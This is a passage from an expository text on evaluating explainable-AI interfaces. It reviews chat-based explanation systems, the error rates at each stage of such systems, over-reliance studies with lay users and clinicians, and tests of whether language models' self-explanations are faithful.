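Experts often have specific suspicions about a model. A cardiologist who suspects that the hospital's model relies on the portable scanner can switch that input off and see the effect at once. Someone watching random changes might wait a long time for the same evidence. If the model has 40 inputs and each view switches off one at random, they would need 28 views for an even chance of seeing the scanner input switched off. Control could therefore help the cardiologist much more than the students, especially when a model has many inputs.

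Hypotheses can also narrow what people look at. A cardiologist who never considers whether the scanner affects the model's output may test only familiar signs of heart disease and be satisfied with the results. Seeing a replay of choices made by a colleague with different suspicions, or even a random selection, might then be more informative than the cardiologist's own choices.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Bove and colleagues cite earlier studies in which five fraud agents liked moving between explanations and doctors asked for similar cases and counterfactuals, but these studies show only what experts want. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people found SHAP charts easier to understand when the accompanying text was specific to the context, while experts saw little difference between specific and generic text and preferred short text. These findings are also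 based on ratings, but they are a reason to expect that experts and lay people will benefit from different features.

An evaluator can study both effects by asking experts to write down what they want to check before they use the controls, then using the logs to see whether they checked it and what else they tried. The model should contain one fault that experts are likely to suspect and one that they are unlikely to suspect. If experts with control are more likely than the replay group to find the first fault but less likely to find the second, the interface should let them run their own tests and also suggest others.

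## Evaluating interfaces that explain in conversation

A clinician types "Why is this patient high risk?" into the hospital's chat interface. The patient has all three findings, so the first hospital model, risk = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0c, gives a risk of 0.9. A language model reads the question and chooses an explanation method, here SHAP, which returns +0.25 for a, +0.15 for b and 0 for c. The language model then turns these numbers into a sentence, which is all the clinician sees. The answer can become unfaithful at each of these steps.

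| Step | Example of an error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | The system ranks the findings for all patients, or explains a patient from earlier in the chat | Compare the operation it runs with the correct one, for many questions |
| Explaining the model | The method gives c a high value | The deletion and infidelity tests used for any attribution |
| Reporting the result | The sentence puts the fall in risk without a at 0.25, when it would be 0.5 | Compare every statement with the method's output and what that output means |

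Suppose the system reads 94% of questions correctly, the method describes the model correctly in 90% of those cases, and the language model reports 85% of those results correctly. The share of answers that survive all three steps is:

0.94 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.72

More than a quarter of the answers are wrong, although no single step has a very high error rate. If a clinician asks five questions and the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.72⁵, or about 19%. Effort is better spent on reporting than on reading, because perfect reporting would raise the 72% to 85%, while perfect reading would raise it only to 77%.

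Checking only the final answer can miss errors at the first step. In the hospital model, finding a is the most important both for this patient and for patients in general, so a system that ran the wrong ranking would still name it. The test questions should therefore include patients for whom the two rankings differ. For the third step, the evaluator can give the language model invented results that contradict medical expectations. If the model still names warning sign c as a reason when the result for c is 0, it is answering from general medical knowledge instead of the results.

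### Reading the question

TalkToModel was an influential early system of this kind. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to translate each question into a short program, such as one that selects patients over 30 and then ranks features by importance for those patients. The system also ran several explanation methods and used the one with the highest fidelity, which gives some protection at the second step.

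To test the first step, turning questions into programs, TalkToModel's developers wrote 50 questions for each of three data sets, together with the correct programs, and had online workers rephrase the questions. The best version of TalkToModel produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. It did much worse on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples. For diabetes, it got 51% of these right, compared with 84% of the others.

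*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface of the same name, released in September 2026, that needs no special training for each data set. It gives a general language model the user's question, the conversation so far and a description of 20 functions. The model replies with which functions to run and what values to use. The interface displays this plan, so a user who asked about one patient can notice if the system is about to rank features for all patients.

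With the best of four language models, the assistant chose exactly the right functions for 94% of the questions in one set of 100 and 93% in another. The paper contrasts this with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems answered different questions about different data. People rephrased the questions for TalkToModel, whereas language models generated 80 of the 100 questions in each newer set, and the researchers then corrected those by hand. Real users may phrase their questions less predictably. Accuracy also depended heavily on the language model, and two of the four scored 74% on one of the sets. The newer design is probably better, but how much better is unknown until someone runs both systems on the same questions.

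An average over all questions can also hide the most dangerous errors. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) built a test of 343 requests, sorted by type, for a version of the assistant that explains a heart disease model. The table shows how often two of the language models responded correctly to some types of request.

| Type of request | Requests | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts |
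|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98 | 94% | 94% |
| Depends on a detail given earlier | 38 | 95% | 71% |
| Leaves out a necessary detail | 34 | 82% | 91% |
| Asks for something the system cannot do | 25 | 64% | 92% |
| Conflicts with the earlier conversation | 15 | 13% | 87% |
| All 343 requests | 343 | 87% | 90% |

The overall scores differ by only three points, but when a request conflicted with the conversation, Gemini almost always went ahead instead of asking what the user meant. When the user had not named a patient, two other models sometimes filled in patient number 0 or 1 without mentioning it. The clinician would then get a faithful and well-written explanation of another patient's risk. An evaluator should therefore report results by question type and include incomplete and contradictory questions, which busy people are likely to ask.

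### Reporting the result

Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, examined the third step. They took 20 questions that people had asked about a credit model or a diabetes model. For each question, they compared a fixed-template answer with one that an OpenAI language model wrote from the same explanation. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the answers, though many rated only some of them.

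| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: plausible | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Experts: useful | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Experts: factually correct | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Experts: factually correct, SHAP answers only | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Lay people: factually correct | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Lay people: factually correct, SHAP answers only | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The experts found the language model's answers more plausible and more useful but less correct, while the lay people's ratings of correctness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. Both groups preferred the language model's answers overall. Its SHAP answers were the least correct because the original interface had reversed the direction of the SHAP bars to make them easier for lay users to read. The prompt explained the reversal, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and described a helpful feature as harmful.

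The experts' SHAP scores come from only 20 ratings of five answers, and raters generally agreed very little about correctness. Comparing each statement with the numbers would have been a better test than asking raters for an impression on a five-point scale. The experts also knew AI rather than medicine or lending, so a cardiologist who does not know how SHAP works might react more like the lay group.

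Templates prevent this kind of error. In the heart disease version of the Explainability Assistant, the language model selects the functions but never receives the results, which the interface displays in prewritten formats. Barbu and colleagues chose this design mainly to keep patient data away from outside companies, but it also prevents the model from misstating a number. However, the answers are less direct. One user complained of getting ranked tables after asking for the single most important factor. The clinician also still has to interpret the table.

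A chat can mislead even when every sentence is true, if some sentences are not about the model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, a chat system offered general background, such as why lenders care about savings. Some participants used it to discuss a credit model that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Among them, those who asked for the background agreed with the faulty model's decisions more than those who did not (4.15 against 3.30 out of 5). Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, an interface should show which statements describe the model and which give general background.

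### Testing each claim before the user sees it

A chat system can also check its own answers by experiment. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. It then tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model again. The system keeps claims that the results support, removes or rewrites those they refute, and leaves out inconclusive ones or words them cautiously.

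Suppose the draft for the hospital patient names a and c as the reasons for the high risk. Removing a lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.4, which supports the first claim, but removing c changes nothing, which refutes the second. This check can catch errors from both the second and third steps, whether SHAP or the language model introduced them. It cannot detect that the system has misread the question and is explaining the wrong patient.

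Kim and colleagues tested the system on three AI players of Crafter, a survival game. They had trained one to seek diamonds, one to collect items and one to avoid fighting. The players sometimes make the same move for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain their moves. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the player would do in an altered situation. The researchers then ran the player and scored faithfulness as the share of predictions that came true. A language model also rated how informative and fluent each explanation was.

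| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation methods | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Chat with explanation methods, no checks | 0.17–0.18 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.99 |
| Chat that reconsiders its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Chat that tests its claims | **0.46** | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Having the language model reconsider its own draft did not help, so the gain came from running the player again. The ratings for informativeness and fluency did not reflect the difference, so a team that evaluated only how well the answers read would have had no reason to add the checks.

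The score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions failed, even though the scoring somewhat favors this system. Both the system and the scoring test claims by altering the situation. The score does not mean that 46% of the statements were true, because each explanation was tested on different predictions, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims gets easier ones.

The checks brought no advantage on three well-known tabular data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The checking system scored 0.70, compared with 0.74 for a language model that had no access to any explanation method and 0.5 for guessing. Language models can use general knowledge of these subjects to predict how a sensible model would behave. A hospital that tests its chat interface on a well-known medical data set could therefore get a good score from a system that never queries the model it is supposed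 to explain.

The checks also have the same weakness as deletion tests. In the redundant hospital model, where either a or b is enough for a high risk, the system could refute the claim that a matters and then the claim that b matters. It can run up to three tests per claim, so it could avoid this by removing both findings together, but only if the language model plans that test. The system used about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) per question with checking, compared with 15,000 without it. No people took part in the evaluation, so nobody knows whether users would understand the models better.

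### Comparing chat with a dashboard

TalkToModel's developers also compared it with a dashboard. Healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning used each interface, in random order, to answer five questions about a diabetes model. Among the healthcare workers, 82% found the chat easier, 84% felt faster with it and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. These percentages are consistent with a group of 45 people. Only 54% of the students, probably seven of 13, said they would be more likely to use the chat.

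Participants answered questions such as "Is glucose more important than age for the model's predictions for data point 49?" A person can type that into the chat almost word for word and copy the reply. The task is a fair test of how easily people can get information from an interface, but it does not show whether they could predict the model's output for another patient.

Krjutškov and colleagues used a similar task with three specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience in the energy sector. A model predicted a building's electricity use, and each specialist answered five questions with a dashboard and five with the Explainability Assistant, a chat interface. The specialists got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard (93%) and all 15 with the chat (100%).

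Everyone used the dashboard first, so practice could easily account for one extra correct answer, and it may also have made the chat seem easier. All three gave the chat the highest rating for future use and rated the dashboard 2 to 4, which is useful feedback on the design. The paper also interprets the specialists' more moderate trust ratings as appropriate caution, but no question required them to accept or reject a prediction, so the study cannot show whether their caution was appropriate.

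The healthcare comparison of October 2026 improved on this by varying the order. It also gave both interfaces the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods, which comes close to information parity. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part online, but Barbu and colleagues excluded five for signs of improper AI use or other dishonest participation motivated by the €25 reward. The remaining five were mostly students. The exclusions may well be justified, but the paper does not give the criteria. If the researchers judged by the quality of the answers, they could have removed people whom an interface had confused. Fixing the criteria beforehand or watching people work would be safer.

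The clearest difference came from a question about which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five correctly named resting blood pressure when using the chat. When using the dashboard, all five instead named a result called thal, the feature that mattered most across all patients. The paper concludes that the dashboard's neighboring charts led people to confuse the two rankings.

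Two participants were unsure whether to answer "thal" or "average of population". The second phrase sounds like the starting value of a SHAP chart for a single patient, so they may instead have been looking at the right chart and wondering whether the starting value counted as a feature. The two interfaces also used different patients, and the paper does not give the correct answer for the dashboard's patient, so the dashboard users who answered "thal" may have been right.

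The chat also confused one participant about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, the participant said it was Gemini, the language model that ran the conversation. The predictions came from a small decision tree that was right for 80% of test patients. A clinician who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by Gemini's reputation. Evaluators can detect the mistake by also asking, "Which system calculated the risk?"

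Participants typically rated the chat two points higher than the other interface on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but rated the two about equally for trust and willingness to use them again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same rating on every measure. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. Because there were only five participants, these results are mainly useful for design.

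### Chat and over-reliance

None of these comparisons measured whether people followed wrong advice. He et al. measured this with 306 online participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other groups could also use one of four interfaces: the dashboard, the chat with ready-made questions, a version of that chat that steered people toward the features they had said were important, or the chat with a large language model.

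| Interface | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with ready-made questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat that steers | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

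Every interface with explanations made people give up correct answers more often than advice alone did. This happened most often with the language model chat, the only interface significantly worse than the dashboard. Chat users followed good advice to correct their own mistakes about as often as dashboard users did. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

The 11% is a rough estimate because the AI was wrong about three of the ten applications, which gave each person at most three chances to keep a correct answer against its advice. The researchers added the language model chat as a follow-up and had not preregistered that comparison. They suggest that fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding. Errors in the language model's reports could also have contributed. The results do not separate these two causes, but an evaluator could do so by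 running the same chat with template answers.

The tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between chat and the dashboard, although the paper's abstract describes both as better with chat. The language model group scored lower on one measure of understanding, which compared the features people said had influenced their own decisions with the model's SHAP ranking. A person who understands the model but disagrees with it would also score low, so the lower score is weak evidence of confusion.

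Experts might resist bad advice better than other users, but there is little evidence about experts using chat. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), Chu, Chen and colleagues had 22 clinicians diagnose lung conditions with a simulated conversational system. The explanation format affected the clinicians' trust, workload and speed but not their accuracy, which was above 95% even when the system made more errors. The task therefore left almost no room for one format to produce more accurate diagnoses than another.

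### When the model explains itself

Suppose the hospital replaces its risk model with a language model that reads the patient's record and answers "high risk". If the clinician asks why, the same model writes a self-explanation. The evaluator has no output from a separate method to compare it with, and so can only test the self-explanation against what the model does.

The usual test of faithfulness is to change a factor that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. If the model says the patient is at high risk because of chest pain, the evaluator removes every mention of chest pain from the record and asks again. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the evaluator should ask about both versions many times. If the answer differs from the original in 30% of runs without chest pain and 10% of runs with the full record, the removal accounts for 20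 percentage points. Removing something the explanation did not mention gives a second comparison, because any edit can affect the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) applied a simpler version of this test to six language models, mostly small or older ones, using 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and cited the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time and asked again. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer in only 19.2% of cases (about 30 of 156), compared with 23.3% for all cited concepts.

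One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. The model's answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the cleft palate and small jaw. The paper calls these two concepts rationalizations. But the model may have used them too, and kept its answer only because the heart defect made them redundant. The test also misses any loss of certainty that does not change the chosen option. For both reasons, the test can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

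Random variation has the opposite effect. When the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, it gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. The paper reports no correction for this in the removal test, so some of the 23.3% may be answers that would have changed anyway. In the newborn example, the answer also changed after the researchers removed "DiGeorge syndrome", a diagnosis that does not appear in the case as printed.

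Cited concepts passed the removal test more often when the model's original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterward. Uncertainty may also explain the difference, because a model that is unsure of its answer is more likely both to be wrong and to change its answer whatever the researcher removes. The study is good evidence that clinicians should not assume a cited symptom was decisive, but it does not establish that four out of five cited symptoms played no part.

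Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They point out that answers vary between runs and can also change with small differences in wording or with the request for an explanation itself. A model may also answer from memory after the relevant words are removed, which is a particular risk with published exam questions. Repeated runs and a fixed format deal with much of the variation. The memory problem is a weaker objection than it seems because, as they acknowledge, an explanation that credits a symptom is misleading if the model would have given the answer from memory.

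Another approach is to use self-explanations in a forward simulation test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar real patient who differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers collected 7,000 such pairs from data on health, business and moral dilemmas, and measured the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

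Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The self-explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Self-explanations also helped with prediction more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a sensible medical argument from any source might help with prediction. The extra benefit suggests that a self-explanation contains information specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to self-knowledge, while Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models have any access to the process behind their answers. Both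 could be partly right. If a model gives age a lot of weight, that tendency may shape both its explanation and its next prediction, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its first prediction.

The results do not contradict the clinical study. An explanation that cites five factors can help with prediction even if only one of them is decisive and the other four fail the removal test.

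Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models predicted the next answer incorrectly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The rate of highly misleading explanations was lower for the leading models (6% to 9%) than for the smallest model (about 15%).

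The predictors in this study were language models, but a hospital could repeat the test with its own clinicians. It should report the share of explanations that made predictions worse as well as the average gain, because a clinician at work can't tell whether a given explanation will make their predictions better or worse.
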